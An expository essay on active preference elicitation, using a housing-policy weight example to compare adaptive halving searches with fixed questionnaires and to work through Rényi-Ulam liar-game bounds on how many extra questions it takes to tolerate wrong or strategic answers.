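# Learning speed and manipulability in active preference elicitation

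## How a learner chooses questions, and what can go wrong with the answers

Active preference elicitation is a method for finding out what a person values by asking a short series of questions, each chosen according to the answers so far. Because it skips whatever earlier answers already settle, it can reach the same accuracy as a questionnaire that asks everyone the same questions while asking far fewer, sometimes ten instead of a thousand. The learner (the program or experimenter asking the questions) uses each answer both to learn about the person and to choose what to ask next. An early mistake can therefore send the rest of the interview in the wrong direction, and a respondent who sees how the procedure works may have a reason to misdirect it deliberately.

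The saving matters because respondents tire. Comparing every pair among 15 alternatives takes 105 judgments (*Adaptive pairwise preference elicitation for decision support*, 2026). Market researchers' "conjoint" surveys, in which people choose between products described by a few attributes, usually have about ten questions (Vayanos, Ye and colleagues, *Robust Active Preference Elicitation*, 2020). Laboratory economists face the same limit when they measure attitudes to risk and delay. In *Dynamically Optimized Sequential Experimentation (DOSE) for Estimating Economic Preference Parameters* (2024), Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues tailored the question sequence to each participant. In simulation, their estimates were about twice as accurate as those of established methods. They then used the procedure in a paid survey of 2,000 Americans.

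Allocation policy is a newer use of active preference elicitation. Johnston, Blessenohl and colleagues (2023), in *Deploying a Robust Active Preference Elicitation Algorithm on MTurk*, asked 193 online workers to choose between rules for giving COVID-19 patients scarce critical-care beds. Developers of language models also rely on people's choices between pairs of responses. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, study which pairs are worth asking a person to label.

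### One weight and 1,024 cells

Vayanos and colleagues had in mind a Los Angeles agency that must divide some 22,000 housing units a year in a city with over 66,000 homeless people on any night. Strip their problem down to two attributes. Every candidate policy has a score for efficiency and a score for equity, and the agency's director values a policy at

w × efficiency + (1 − w) × equity,

where w is a number between 0 and 1 that she could not state if asked. She can, however, choose between two policies. Suppose policy A beats policy B by g points on efficiency and trails it by d points on equity. She prefers A exactly when wg is larger than (1 − w)d, which is to say when w is larger than d/(g + d). So a choice between two policies amounts to the question "is w above c?", with c = d/(g + d), and whoever designs the pair can put c wherever they like. Equal gain and loss gives c = 1/2. A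 loss three times the gain gives c = 3/4.

If the range from 0 to 1 is divided into 1,024 equal cells, the learner's task is to find the cell that contains w. Wei, Liu and Xu (2026), in *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility and Univariate Nonlinear Utility Functions*, describe the procedure in five steps: start with a set of candidate values, design a question from the current set, observe the choice, update the set, and stop if the set is small enough or otherwise repeat. Here the first question is c = 1/2, and either answer leaves 512 cells. For a director whose true weight is 0.3, the answers are below 1/2, above 1/4, below 3/8, below 5/16 and so on. Ten answers leave one cell, about a thousandth of the range wide, because halving 1,024 ten times gives 1.

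A list of "is it above c?" questions written in advance does far worse. There are 1,023 boundaries between the cells and the list has to include all of them. Leave one out, and two people whose weights lie just either side of it will give identical answers from start to finish. (The trouble lies in the kind of question. If one could ask "is the third binary digit of your weight a 1?", ten questions fixed in advance would do, but no pair of policies poses that question.)

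The number of questions a method needs to reach a stated accuracy is its *query complexity*, which is 10 for the halving search and 1,023 for the fixed list. Ten is the minimum, because nine yes-or-no answers can produce only 512 different records, too few to tell all 1,024 cells apart. Doubling the precision adds one question to the halving search and doubles the fixed list. Nowak (2009), in *The Geometry of Generalized Binary Search*, generalizes the minimum: picking out one of N candidates takes at least log N questions (logarithm to base 2), and a method within a constant factor of that is near-optimal. Emamjomeh-Zadeh, Kempe and Singhal (2017), in *Deterministic and Probabilistic Binary Search in Graphs*, proved that log n correct answers suffice to find a target among the n points of any connected undirected network, not just a line, provided each answer gives the direction of the target.

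Active questioning doesn't always save so many answers. Dasgupta (2005), in *Coarse sample complexity bounds for active learning*, compares learning a threshold on a line with learning an interval on it. For a threshold, active questioning cuts the number of answers needed for an error rate of ε from about 1/ε to about log(1/ε). An interval is like the preference of someone who likes a drink only when its sweetness falls in one narrow band. Until a question lands inside the band, every answer is "no" and rules out only one small band among many. If the band covers a hundredth of the range, finding it takes on the order of a hundred questions, however cleverly the learner picks them. After the first "yes", the learner can find both edges by halving.

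### Deleting candidates or reweighting them

The *version space* is the set of candidates consistent with all the answers so far (*Generalized Binary Search For Split-Neighborly Problems*, 2018). In the housing example, it is always a run of neighbouring cells. With many attributes, the remaining weights form a many-sided solid, and each answer removes a piece with a flat cut.

Deleting everything inconsistent with an answer is a *hard update*. It is fast and needs no probabilities, but it treats every answer as certain. Wei and colleagues explicitly state that the cutting method requires the person's response to be free of error and correctly recorded. Halving is brittle because a deleted candidate never comes back, so one wrong answer can permanently remove the correct candidate.

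A *Bayesian update* keeps all the candidates and attaches a probability to each. After an answer, the learner multiplies each candidate's probability by the chance that a person with that weight would have given that answer, then rescales so that the total is 1. In the notation of Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, with ω for the unknown weights, Q for the question and q for the answer,

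P(ω | Q, q) ∝ P(q | Q, ω) × P(ω).

Suppose the designer assumes that answers are right nine times in ten. If the director says "above 1/2", the probability of the upper half of the range rises from 50% to 90%, and that of the lower half falls to 10%. If the same question then gets the same answer, the upper half rises to nearly 99%, provided the two errors are independent. If it gets the opposite answer, both halves return to 50%. An assumed error rate of zero produces a hard update, which deletes candidates that contradict the answer by multiplying their weight by zero. Any other rate produces a conservative update, which lowers a candidate's weight without deleting it.

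The term P(q | Q, ω) is the *response model*, the learner's assumption about how answers depend on values. A flat one-in-ten error rate is the crudest version. The usual choice is the logistic or Bradley-Terry model, in which errors become likelier as the options get closer:

P(person chooses A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β[u(A) − u(B)])).

Here u is the value the person places on each option, and β measures how consistent the person is. When β = 1, the person is equally likely to choose either of two options with the same value. They choose the higher-valued option 73% of the time if the values differ by 1, and 95% of the time if they differ by 3. As β grows, the person stops choosing the lower-valued option by mistake.

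In the housing example, u(A) − u(B) = (g + d)(w − c), so the director's reliability depends on how far the threshold c is from her own weight w. If g + d is 10 points, she answers correctly 95% of the time when w and c are 0.3 apart, but only about 50% of the time when they are 0.001 apart. A halving search moves towards the point where she is indifferent, so its last few questions are among the hardest for her to answer correctly.

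The formula is an assumption about people, and it can be wrong. The standard version assumes that a person responds only to total value. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), a paper on robots that learn from comparisons, gives each feature in each question its own consistency parameter, so the model can describe someone who ignores a feature when choosing. *Misspecification* is a mismatch between the learner's model and how the person actually answers, and a wrong β is its mildest form.

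### Halving against information gain

Two rules for picking the next question dominate the literature. One is to halve: choose the question that splits the version space, or the probability spread over it, as evenly as possible. The other is to maximise expected information gain, the average drop in uncertainty about the person's values that the answer will bring. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, rewrote that quantity in a form that is easy to compute:

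gain = H[answer] − average over candidates of H[answer | candidate].

H is entropy, a measure of unpredictability that equals 1 bit for a fair coin and 0 for a certainty. The first term measures how unpredictable the answer is given everything learned so far. The second subtracts the unpredictability that would remain even if the learner knew the person's values exactly. A good question has an answer that is hard to predict now but would be easy to predict if the learner knew which candidate described the person's values.

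With error-free answers and all 1,024 cells equally likely, the question at c = 1/2 yields one bit of information and a question at c = 1/4 yields 0.81 bits. The bottom entry of the fixed list, c = 1/1,024, yields only about 0.01 bits, which is why working up that list takes so long. If every answer has a one-in-ten chance of being wrong, the middle question yields 0.53 bits but is still the best. The two rules therefore select the same question as long as all questions are equally error-prone.

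Halving and information gain choose different questions when some questions are harder to answer than others. Bıyık and colleagues imagine a household robot learning how fast to move, with speeds from 0 to 10 metres per second equally likely at the start. A learner that only halves the range asks whether the user prefers 4.9 or 5.1, which nobody can answer. Bıyık and colleagues also prove that "volume removal", the popular version of halving in robotics, gives its best possible score to a question that offers the same option twice. The score is high when the answer is unpredictable, even if that is only because the options are identical. Information gain subtracts the respondent's own uncertainty, so the duplicate pair scores zero. In their simulations it also led to faster learning, and users found its questions easier.

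The housing agency can use the same repair. Two policies that differ by five points each way test c = 1/2, as do two that differ by a tenth of a point each way, but the difference in value is fifty times larger for the first pair.

Zhao and Jun, by contrast, single out near-ties as the informative pairs, but their learner has a different task. It must predict the winner of every pair in a given pool, and it cannot redesign the pairs to make them easier. It needs more labels for a pair whose gap could still be positive or negative, but not for one whose winner is already clear, even if the size of the gap is very uncertain. I read the two papers more as scoring questions for different purposes than as contradicting each other.

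*Targeted Active Learning for Preference-Based Treatment Effects on Multivariate Outcomes* (2026) scores each question to clinicians by how much the answer would reveal about a treatment's effect. Learning the clinicians' trade-offs matters only to the extent that it helps estimate that effect.

Under both rules, the learner plans only one question ahead. Planning the whole tree of questions and answers optimally is computationally intractable in general, as Nowak notes, but planning one step ahead often comes close to the optimum. The learner also has to decide when to stop asking. Bıyık and colleagues assign each question a penalty, such as the time it takes, and show that a learner using information gain should stop when every remaining question's penalty exceeds the value of the information it is expected to provide.

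### Three sources of bad answers

*Random mistakes* are the mildest case. In Nowak's model, each answer is wrong with some probability below one half, independently of the others, so asking a question several times and taking the majority answer reduces the error. Real answers do vary this way. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) cites a study in which people chose which of two patients should receive a kidney and saw some pairs again on later days. For certain pairs, 10 to 18% of the choices differed from the person's own majority choice.

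Errors may not be independent, however. Someone who has misread "years waiting" as "years of life expected" will make the same error every time the pair appears, and a bored respondent may click the left-hand option for the last five questions. Theorists cover such cases by allowing up to C arbitrary wrong answers, where C is called the corruption budget. They assume nothing about which answers are wrong or why, so a guarantee has to hold for the most damaging placement of errors. The idea goes back to a guessing game posed by the mathematicians Alfréd Rényi and Stanisław Ulam, in which the player who answers may sometimes lie. Emamjomeh-Zadeh and colleagues distinguish versions with independent errors, a fixed number of lies, and lies up to a fixed fraction of all answers.

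*Deliberate lies told for gain* raise a different problem. Economists usually pay experimental subjects according to their choices, and Echenique and Prasad (2019), in *Incentive Compatible Active Learning*, point out that a subject who understands an adaptive procedure can answer early questions falsely to get more profitable ones later. A respondent may also care about the conclusion itself. Suppose the housing director's true weight is 0.3, but she wants equity to count for almost everything in the final policy, so she answers every question as if her weight were 0.05. Extra questions can correct for a few wrong answers, but they can't expose a consistent lie, because her answers are exactly those an honest person with a weight of 0.05 would give. Repeating the questions only makes the learner more confident in 0.05, so preventing the lie requires changing her reason for telling it.

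### Two meanings of manipulability

*Manipulability* therefore refers to two quantities. One is the largest shift in the estimate that a few changed answers can cause. Let ŵ be the procedure's estimate when the person answers every question truthfully. Let ŵ′ be its estimate when at most k answers are reversed and the person answers all the other questions truthfully, including any that the procedure asks because of the reversals. The manipulability at k is the maximum of |ŵ′ − ŵ| over every choice of reversed answers and every true weight.

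*Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) gives a closely related definition for public leaderboards built from people's votes between pairs of models. A ranking is robust at level α if removing a fraction α of the votes can never change which models make up the top k. Removing votes leaves the remaining votes unchanged, but in active elicitation a changed answer also changes the questions that come after it, so the definition has to account for the rest of the altered interview.

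The other quantity is the respondent's gain from lying. Write U(s, w) for the payoff to a person with true weight w who follows answering strategy s. The gain is

max over s of U(s, w) − U(truth, w).

A procedure is *incentive compatible* if this gain is zero or negligible. For one class of problems, Echenique and Prasad give an algorithm in which, with high probability, no strategy raises the payoff by more than a chosen tolerance τ.

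A procedure can do badly on one measure and well on the other. A shopper answering an adaptive questionnaire that recommends a laptop bag may get a poor recommendation after a single mistaken answer, but she gains nothing by lying because she will be the one using the bag. Conversely, if the housing agency receives a grant only when the estimate of the director's weight is above 0.300, a tiny shift from 0.299 to 0.301 earns it the whole grant.

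## What one wrong answer does to a halving search

The housing director's true weight on efficiency is 0.30, which falls in cell 307 if the 1,024 cells are numbered 0 to 1,023. The first question effectively tests whether her weight is above 0.5. She clicks the wrong policy, so the learner records a yes. A hard update then deletes cells 0 to 511, including hers.

She truthfully answers no to the other nine questions, which are whether her weight is above 0.75, 0.625, 0.5625, and so on down to 0.501. The only remaining cell is number 512, which runs from 0.5 to just under 0.501. The learner's estimate is 0.5, which appears accurate to a thousandth but is off by 0.2.

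Nine of the ten answers were true, but together they show only that her weight is below 0.501. Only the false answer places it above 0.5, and no later question tests that. *Contextual Search in the Presence of Irrational Agents* (Krishnamurthy, Lykouris and colleagues, 2020) calls binary search methods brittle for this reason.

### Early mistakes can cost the most

Before question j, the surviving range has width 2^−(j−1), and the question cuts it into two halves of width 2^−j. A wrong answer sends the search into the half that does not contain her true weight. Every later truthful answer points back towards that weight, so the search ends in the cell beside the threshold she got wrong. The displacement is therefore the distance from her weight to that threshold, which can't exceed 2^−j. This limit is half the original range for the first question, a quarter for the second and about a thousandth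 for the tenth. A second mistake can only push the search further away.

The bound on the error from a wrong answer shrinks at every step, but the actual error does not always do so. A wrong answer to the director's third question (threshold 0.375) would cause an error of 0.075, while a wrong answer to her second (threshold 0.25) would cause an error of only 0.05, because her weight is closer to 0.25.

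### No spare answers

There are exactly as many possible strings of ten yes-or-no answers as there are cells, and each string corresponds to one cell. The director's string, a yes followed by nine noes, is what an honest person with a weight of 0.5005 would have given, so no analysis of the ten answers can tell the two people apart. Whenever q questions separate 2^q candidates, every string of answers matches some candidate, so a wrong answer leads to the wrong candidate without producing a contradiction.

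The Global Preferences Survey used an interview of this kind to measure the patience of 80,000 people in 76 countries. Each person made five linked choices between money today and more money in a year. *Global Evidence on Economic Preferences* (Falk, Becker and colleagues, 2018) prints the whole tree of questions. The first choice is between 100 euros today and 154 euros in 12 months. The later amount then rises to 185 euros for anyone who takes the money today and falls to 125 euros for anyone who prefers to wait. Five answers can form 2^5, or 32, sequences, and each leads to a different one of the 32 levels of patience, so no sequence is left over to indicate a wrong answer.

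A respondent who would wait a year for 110 euros, but not for less, reaches level 29 of 32 if she answers honestly. If she slips on the first question and says "today", the later offers are 185, 169, 161 and 158 euros. She accepts all four and finishes at level 16, the same level as someone who demands a return of more than 50% to wait a year. The survey combines the tree with a question asking people to rate their own willingness to wait from 0 to 10, which reduces the effect of such a slip.

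Unlike a perfect halving search, the fixed list of 1,023 threshold questions has *redundancy*: it includes more questions than are needed when every answer is right, and the surplus makes a wrong answer visible. An honest person says yes to every threshold below her weight and no to every threshold above it, so only 1,024 of the 2^1,023 possible answer strings match a possible weight. If the director gets the question at 0.5 wrong, the record shows 307 yeses followed by noes with a single yes among them, and it is obvious which answer to distrust. If the learner picks the cell that contradicts the fewest answers, one mistake can move the estimate by at most two cells.

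### Ten fixed questions are no safer

The long list differs from the halving search in being both fixed and long. A hypothetical questionnaire of ten questions about the binary digits of the cell number is fixed but as short as the search, so comparing the two isolates the effect of adaptivity. *Non-Adaptive Policies for 20 Questions Target Localization* (Variani, Lahouel and colleagues, 2015) shows that with n honest answers both methods guarantee an error of at most 1/2^(n+1), the best possible. A fixed list of n questions about intervals can guarantee only 1/(2(n+1)). With ten questions, the guarantees are 1/2,048 and 1/22.

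In binary, 307 is 0100110011. If the first digit is wrong, the number becomes 1100110011, which is 819. The estimate is then off by 0.5, compared with 0.2 for the halving search. The table shows the effect of one wrong answer at several positions.

| Wrong answer | Halving search ends in cell | Error | Digit questions end in cell | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 512 | 0.200 | 819 | 0.500 |
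| 2nd | 255 | 0.051 | 51 | 0.250 |
| 3rd | 384 | 0.075 | 435 | 0.125 |
| 4th | 320 | 0.013 | 371 | 0.063 |
| 5th | 287 | 0.020 | 275 | 0.031 |
| 10th | 306 | 0.001 | 306 | 0.001 |

In the digit questionnaire, a wrong answer to question j always moves the final estimate by 2^−j, because the later truthful answers only fill in the remaining digits. In the halving search, a wrong answer moves the estimate by at most 2^−j, and for early questions by about half that on average over all possible weights, because the later truthful answers bring the search as close to the true weight as the remaining cells allow. Manipulability at one changed answer is 0.5 for both methods because it takes the worst case over all weights. The digit questionnaire reaches 0.5 for everybody, but the halving search reaches it only for people at the very ends of the range.

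Some wrong answers thus do more damage than others in short questionnaires generally. *Unequal Error Protection Querying Policies for the Noisy 20 Questions Problem* (Chung, Sadler and colleagues, 2016) treats a list of questions as a code sent over a noisy line and gives the leading digits more protection than the trailing ones. In an example with ten noisy answers and three digits to learn, Variani and colleagues found that the best plan was to ask about the first digit six times, the second three times and the third once.

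Adaptivity helps when there is room for extra questions. In *On Playing "Twenty Questions" with a Liar*, Dhagat, Gács and Winkler (2004) analyse the guessing game with lies limited to a fixed fraction of all answers. A questioner who adapts can find the target if that fraction is below a third, but one who must submit every question in advance needs it to be no more than a quarter when there are many candidates. The gap is wider if only threshold questions are allowed. The adaptive questioner's limit is still one third, while a fixed list fails at any constant fraction of lies once there are enough candidates. The halving search is fragile because it lacks redundancy, and replacing it with the same number of questions chosen in advance would not fix that.

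### What can still be said against adaptivity

One reasonable counterargument is that early answers decide which questions the learner never asks. After the director's wrong answer, the learner never asks her about thresholds below 0.5, where all the useful questions are. Survey researchers see the same problem in questionnaires where an opening answer determines whether follow-up questions appear. *Skip sequencing* (2008) describes a model of this as "contagion", in which one error can spread to every remaining item in the sequence. It cites results by Hill suggesting that these induced errors reduce reliability at least as much as the original wrong answers.

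Informative questions also tend to be the ones people are least sure how to answer. Most computerised ability tests choose items that the test-taker has an even chance of getting right, according to *The impacts of computer adaptive testing from a variety of perspectives*, because such items reveal the most. A halving search also ends on close calls, so it produces more wrong answers than a list of mostly easy questions would. But the error from a wrong answer equals the distance between the threshold and the true weight, which is small in a close call. Someone with a weight of 0.4995 may well get the first question wrong, but she will end up only one cell away. The digit questionnaire doesn't limit the error in this way. Her cell is 511, or 0111111111 in binary, and a wrong first digit turns it into 1,023, at the far end of the range.

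Lapses of attention are more dangerous, since a person can misread an easy question as readily as a hard one. Hearing researchers have long dealt with them. Soranzo and Grassi (2014), in *PSYCHOACOUSTICS*, compare three families of procedure for finding the faintest sound or smallest difference a listener can detect. The fastest, based on maximum likelihood, jumps across the whole range in its first few trials, and a lapse can distort its estimate, especially in the first five trials. The two slower ones, a staircase that moves in modest steps and a method called PEST, are relatively insensitive to lapses. All three are adaptive, but they differ in how much evidence they collect before narrowing the search to one region.

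Asking more questions does not by itself correct an early error, however. *I've Fallen and I Can't Get Up* (Rulison and Loken, 2009) found that in adaptive ability tests, early mistakes by strong students led to considerable underestimates even after 45 items. Lucky early guesses by weak students biased their estimates much less. Strong students' estimates recovered faster when the scoring model allowed for able students missing easy items and started from a less informative prior. The redundancy in 45 items helps the learner only if its update rule allows for early answers being wrong.

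The strongest evidence against adaptivity comes from *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias* (2022). It reports 1,000 simulations in which a learner estimated people's preferences from choices such as an even chance of winning or losing $10 versus no change. The learner's formula for how people value these options was wrong. Over 100 questions, choosing questions adaptively led to systematically worse predictions than choosing them at random. Both learners asked the same number of questions, so a shortage of questions can't explain the difference. Adaptivity itself did harm here, but the underlying fault was the misspecified model, which is a different problem from one false answer given to a learner whose model is otherwise right.

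### A run of answers in one direction

The director's record contains a hint that the first answer was wrong, because all nine later answers pointed back towards the threshold at 0.5. If every cell is equally likely and all answers are honest, each answer is as likely to point up as down. The chance that m answers in a row all point back towards an earlier threshold is then 2^−m, or 1 in 32 for five answers and 1 in 512 for nine.

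A run of nine is strong evidence that the first answer was wrong. Suppose one person in ten gets the first question wrong and everybody answers the rest correctly. Out of 5,120 people, 512 make the mistake, and all of them produce the run. Of the 4,608 who answer the first question correctly, only 9 produce it. So about 98% of the people who produce a run of nine made the mistake. If only one person in a hundred gets the first question wrong, the figure is still 84%.

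This calculation assumes that weights are spread evenly, but many people may sincerely want efficiency and equity to count equally, which is a weight of 0.5. A weight just above 0.5 produces the same run, so a run is a good reason to ask another question, but not to overrule the respondent. A run is also weaker evidence of a later mistake. After a wrong answer to the eighth question, only two questions remain, and both answers would point back toward the eighth question's value a quarter of the time by chance. The error from a mistake that late is at most 1/256 of the range.

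In other fields, too, a run of moves in one direction is a sign that the estimate is far off. In adaptive tests, Rulison and Loken describe an estimate that drops at the start and then climbs until the test ends. PEST, which estimates a listener's threshold, doubles its step from the fourth consecutive move in one direction, on the assumption that the threshold must still be far away. Unlike a halving search, PEST can move back past where it started.

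A halving search needs a deliberate check for wrong answers, and one question across the old boundary is enough to signal a possible error. Repeating the question at exactly 0.5 would work poorly because a person whose weight really is 0.5005 is almost indifferent there, and someone who misread that pair of policies may misread it again. A new pair with its threshold at 0.4 works better. If the gain and loss add up to 30 points, the logistic response model gives a 95% chance that the person at 0.5005 says yes and a 95% chance that the director at 0.30 says no. The check would miss someone whose true weight is 0.45, but her estimate is off by only 0.05.

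A no contradicts the first answer without showing which of the two is false, so the learner needs a third answer to find out. It must also have kept a record of the cells it deleted so that it can restore them. Dhagat and colleagues' questioner runs a check after each midpoint question by asking again about the old endpoint that the new interval would keep. If the answers clash, the questioner discards the whole contradictory group, which must contain at least one lie, and returns to the previous, larger interval. With the director, the learner would ask about 0.5 again right after she said "below 0.75", and her truthful answer would expose the contradiction at the third question.

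A related method, "verified backtracking", dates from work by Feige and colleagues in 1994. *Local Search with Correlated Randomness* (Xu, 2026) describes a learner using this method as repeating each question, taking the majority answer on whether the target lies in the current interval, and backing up if it does not. With independent errors, the number of questions still grows only logarithmically with the number of cells. Xu studies errors that depend on earlier ones, which can produce a run of wrong answers. The method still works if the errors keep enough randomness overall, but the bound on the number of questions can rise from proportional to the depth of the search to proportional to its cube.

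## The number of extra questions that error tolerance costs

Ten yes-or-no answers are just enough to pick out one of 1,024 cells, so none are left over to expose a mistake. Mathematicians worked out how many extra answers a questioner needs by studying a guessing game. One player thinks of one of N items, and the other has to name it by asking yes-or-no questions. The first player may lie up to k times, and the questioner knows k but not which answers are false.

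Alfréd Rényi described the game in 1961. Stanisław Ulam came up with it independently, and in his 1976 memoirs he asked how many questions it takes to find one of a million items when one answer may be a lie. A "lie" here is any false answer, whatever the reason, so k is the same as the corruption budget.

### Counting the possible records

Suppose the questioner asks q questions in all. The item and the positions of the lies together fix the whole record of answers, because each question depends only on the answers before it. Two different placements of lies for the same item always produce different records. (At the first place where they differ, the question is the same and the answers are opposite.) So each item accounts for one record with no lies, q records with one lie, and in general C(q, i) records with i lies, where C(q, i) is the number of ways to choose i positions out of q. No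 record may belong to two items, or the questioner could not tell them apart. Since there are only 2^q records,

N × [C(q, 0) + C(q, 1) + … + C(q, k)] ≤ 2^q.

For N = 1,024 and one lie, 13 questions are too few because each cell needs 14 records, or 14,336 in total, and only 8,192 exist. With 14 questions, the cells need 15,360 records, which fit within the 16,384 available. The same calculation gives a minimum of 18 questions for two lies and 21 for three.

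The bound goes back to the coding theorist Elwyn Berlekamp in the 1960s. Meeting it is necessary but not always sufficient. With three items and one lie, the bound allows four questions, but five are needed. The bound also assumes that any kind of question can be asked, whereas a choice between two housing policies can only show whether the director's weight is above some threshold. *Coping with Errors in Binary Search Procedures*, by Rivest, Meyer and colleagues, proved that a search limited to threshold questions never needs more than k questions beyond the counting minimum.

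The obvious alternative is to ask each of the ten halving questions 2k + 1 times and take the majority answer, which is correct even if up to k answers are lies. The learner can ask fewer questions by stopping the repetition as soon as one answer has come up k + 1 times, since at least one of those answers must be true.

| Lies allowed | Counting minimum | Enough with threshold questions | Repeat until k + 1 agree | Repeat 2k + 1 times |
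|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 14 | 15 | 21 | 30 |
| 2 | 18 | 20 | 32 | 50 |
| 3 | 21 | 24 | 43 | 70 |

Protecting against one mistake takes four or five extra questions, and protecting against three takes between 11 and 14. Repetition requires many extra questions because it protects every question against the maximum number of lies, although the respondent can use each lie only once.

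### Balancing weights instead of halving

Rivest and colleagues get close to the minimum by having the questioner split the candidates' total weight in half, rather than their number. A candidate's weight is the number of ways the lies still allowed could fall among the remaining questions if that candidate were correct. With one lie allowed and j questions to go, a candidate that fits every answer so far has weight j + 1. A candidate that contradicts one answer has weight 1, and a candidate that contradicts two is eliminated.

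The weight that would remain after a yes and the weight that would remain after a no always add up to the current total, so a question that splits the weight evenly halves the total whichever answer comes back. An answerer who always picks the heavier side leaves at least half the total after each question. Rivest and colleagues use this strategy to prove the counting bound.

The housing director from the earlier example has a true weight of 0.30, and the plan is 14 questions with one mistake allowed. She gets the first question wrong by answering "above 0.5", so each of the 512 upper cells now weighs 14 and each of the 512 lower cells weighs 1. The second question splits the total weight evenly at 0.73, slightly closer to the doubtful lower half than the 0.75 a plain halving search would use. She then truthfully answers "below" each time, which moves the next two thresholds to 0.60 and 0.53.

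By then only 34 cells fit all four answers. They weigh 11 each, or 374 together, and another 73 cells that contradict only the fourth answer weigh 1 each. The lower half of the range weighs 512, more than all of these combined, so balancing the weights puts the fifth threshold at 0.44, on the other side of the old boundary. This provides a check across that boundary without anyone having to design one. She truthfully says "below" once more. That leaves 480 cells, each of which contradicts exactly one answer, so the one allowed lie has already been told and the remaining answers must be true. Nine ordinary halving questions then find cell 307, for a total of 14.

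Ulam's own question took longer to settle. *A Simple Solution to Ulam's Liar Game with One Lie* (Osthus and Watkinson, 2007) reports that earlier bounds left open whether a million items needed 25 questions or 26. Andrzej Pelc then found the exact answer for every number of items N. For even N, it is the smallest whole number q that satisfies N ≤ 2^q/(q + 1). This gives 25 questions for a million items, compared with 20 without lies, and exactly 14 for 1,024 items.

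Osthus and Watkinson also describe a simple strategy. For 1,024 cells, the questioner first asks for the ten binary digits. The answers leave 11 candidates: the number they spell, and the ten numbers that differ from it in one digit. The questioner then asks whether the cell is in a group containing the spelled number and four of the others. If the answer is "no", either that answer or an earlier one was false, so no more lies are possible, and three more questions are enough to identify the cell among the seven remaining candidates. A "yes" leaves the spelled number and four others, and the questioner repeats the step with a smaller group.

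No pair of policies lets us ask that question about a group of scattered cells. Dhagat and colleagues proved that with digit questions alone, the minimum for one lie is 21 questions, which is no better than repetition with early stopping in the table. This is because an answer about one digit gives no information about another, so the only way to check it is to ask again. Threshold questions overlap, so a single question can both narrow the search and test an earlier answer. For example, "below 0.44" contradicts an earlier answer of "above 0.5".

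### What one more lie costs

For a fixed number of lies, Rivest and colleagues' result comes to

log N + k log log N + O(k log k)

questions, with logarithms to base 2. The last term depends on the number of lies but not on N. The middle term grows extraordinarily slowly: log log N is 3.3 for 1,024 cells, 4.3 for a million and 4.9 for a billion.

Dagan, Filmus and colleagues (2018) explain in *The entropy of lies* where the double logarithm comes from. By the end of the game, the record identifies both the item and the false answers. Identifying which of q answers was false takes log q bits, or about log log N, since q is roughly log N. Their method keeps the number of extra questions close to this figure by checking for the pattern in the director's first interview, a run of answers all pointing back towards an earlier threshold. After question d, it waits for about log d further answers.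 It asks question d another 2k + 1 times only if those answers fit the pattern, then takes the majority and, if the original answer was false, restarts from there. Each lie therefore adds about log d questions plus the recheck questions.

Prior knowledge reduces both the number of questions needed without lies and the number added per lie. If the learner initially gives a cell probability μ, finding it takes about log(1/μ) questions, plus a further k log log(1/μ) to tolerate k lies. *Sequence prediction under a lying oracle* (2026) restates this result. A cell to which the designer gives a probability of 1 in 64 needs about 6 questions plus 2.6 per lie, compared with 10 plus 3.3 when all 1,024 cells are equally likely. People with unusual values, whose cells start with a low probability, therefore need longer interviews and more extra questions per lie.

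*Sorting and Searching With a Faulty Comparison Oracle* (Long, 1992) shows that the same algorithm needs at most 8 ln N + 5k + 1 questions. Each additional lie therefore adds at most about five questions to the guarantee, rather than a growing number as the k log k term might suggest. For small k, this bound is far too high. It gives 62 questions for one lie among 1,024 cells, when 15 are enough.

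### When a fixed share of the answers is false

A person who answers 100 questions will usually make more mistakes than a person who answers ten, so it is often more realistic to limit the share of false answers than their number. *Three Thresholds for a Liar* (Spencer and Winkler, 1992) established three such limits: 1/4 for a fixed list, 1/3 for an adaptive questioner, and 1/2 if the answerer must also keep within the limit at every stage, so that even the first five answers can't contain more than their share of lies.

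Below each threshold, the questioner can win with a number of questions proportional to log N. Above it, no number of questions is enough once there are more than a few items.

The limit of 1/4 follows from comparing pairs of items. For a fixed list of questions, each item has its own string of truthful answers. A question can separate only about half of all pairs, so among many items, some two must have strings that differ on at most about half the questions. The answerer can answer half of those questions as if one item were the target and half as if the other were. Each item then fits the answers if about a quarter of them are false, so the questioner cannot tell which item is the target.

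An adaptive questioner can see which two items are in contention and stop asking questions on which they agree, so that every answer counts against one or the other. To keep two items possible, the answerer needs a third in contention, and *List Decoding Bounds for Binary Codes with Noiseless Feedback* (Gupta and Zhang, 2024) explains how this works. Any yes-or-no question puts at least two of the three items on the same side. The answerer sides with the majority, so each answer contradicts at most one item, and q answers produce at most q contradictions, an average of at most q/3 per item. If the contradictions are spread unevenly, the answerer waits until the item with the second-fewest has q/3 of them and then always answers in its favour. By then, the item with the fewest has so few that it can't exceed q/3 either. Both items therefore remain possible if a third of the answers can be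 false.

Spencer and Winkler's questioner can get arbitrarily close to that limit. *Binary Error-Correcting Codes with Minimal Noiseless Feedback* (Gupta, Guruswami and Zhang, 2022) describes how the questioner ranks the candidates by how many answers each one contradicts, then asks whether the correct one is in an odd-numbered position. This puts the first and third candidates on one side of the question and the second on the other, so either answer contradicts at least one of the top three. A list of questions written in advance can't do this, because the ranking depends on the answers.

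The threshold of 1/2 is a poor guide to interviews because the rule behind it limits the share of lies after every answer, not just at the end. With a limit of 40%, for example, the first two answers must be true, since 40% of two is less than one. This excludes the mistake that ruined the director's halving search.

Adaptivity saves far more questions when the questions are thresholds. To tolerate one lie, an adaptive questioner needs at most 15 questions, while a fixed list needs 3,069, because a theorem of Dhagat and colleagues requires it to include each of the 1,023 boundaries three times.

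If up to a tenth of the answers may be false, lengthening a fixed list of questions doesn't help, because a longer list also allows more lies. A fixed list of 20 or more threshold questions can then distinguish at most six cells, and a list of digit questions can distinguish 32. The adaptive questioner still needs only 15 questions to distinguish all 1,024 cells, since a tenth of 15 allows just one lie.

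### Trusted and discarded answers

Keeping a weight for every candidate takes some computation, but Dhagat and colleagues' backtracking questioner needs only two piles of answers. The trusted pile holds pairs of answers, one for each end of the current interval. The discarded pile holds groups of answers that contradict one another.

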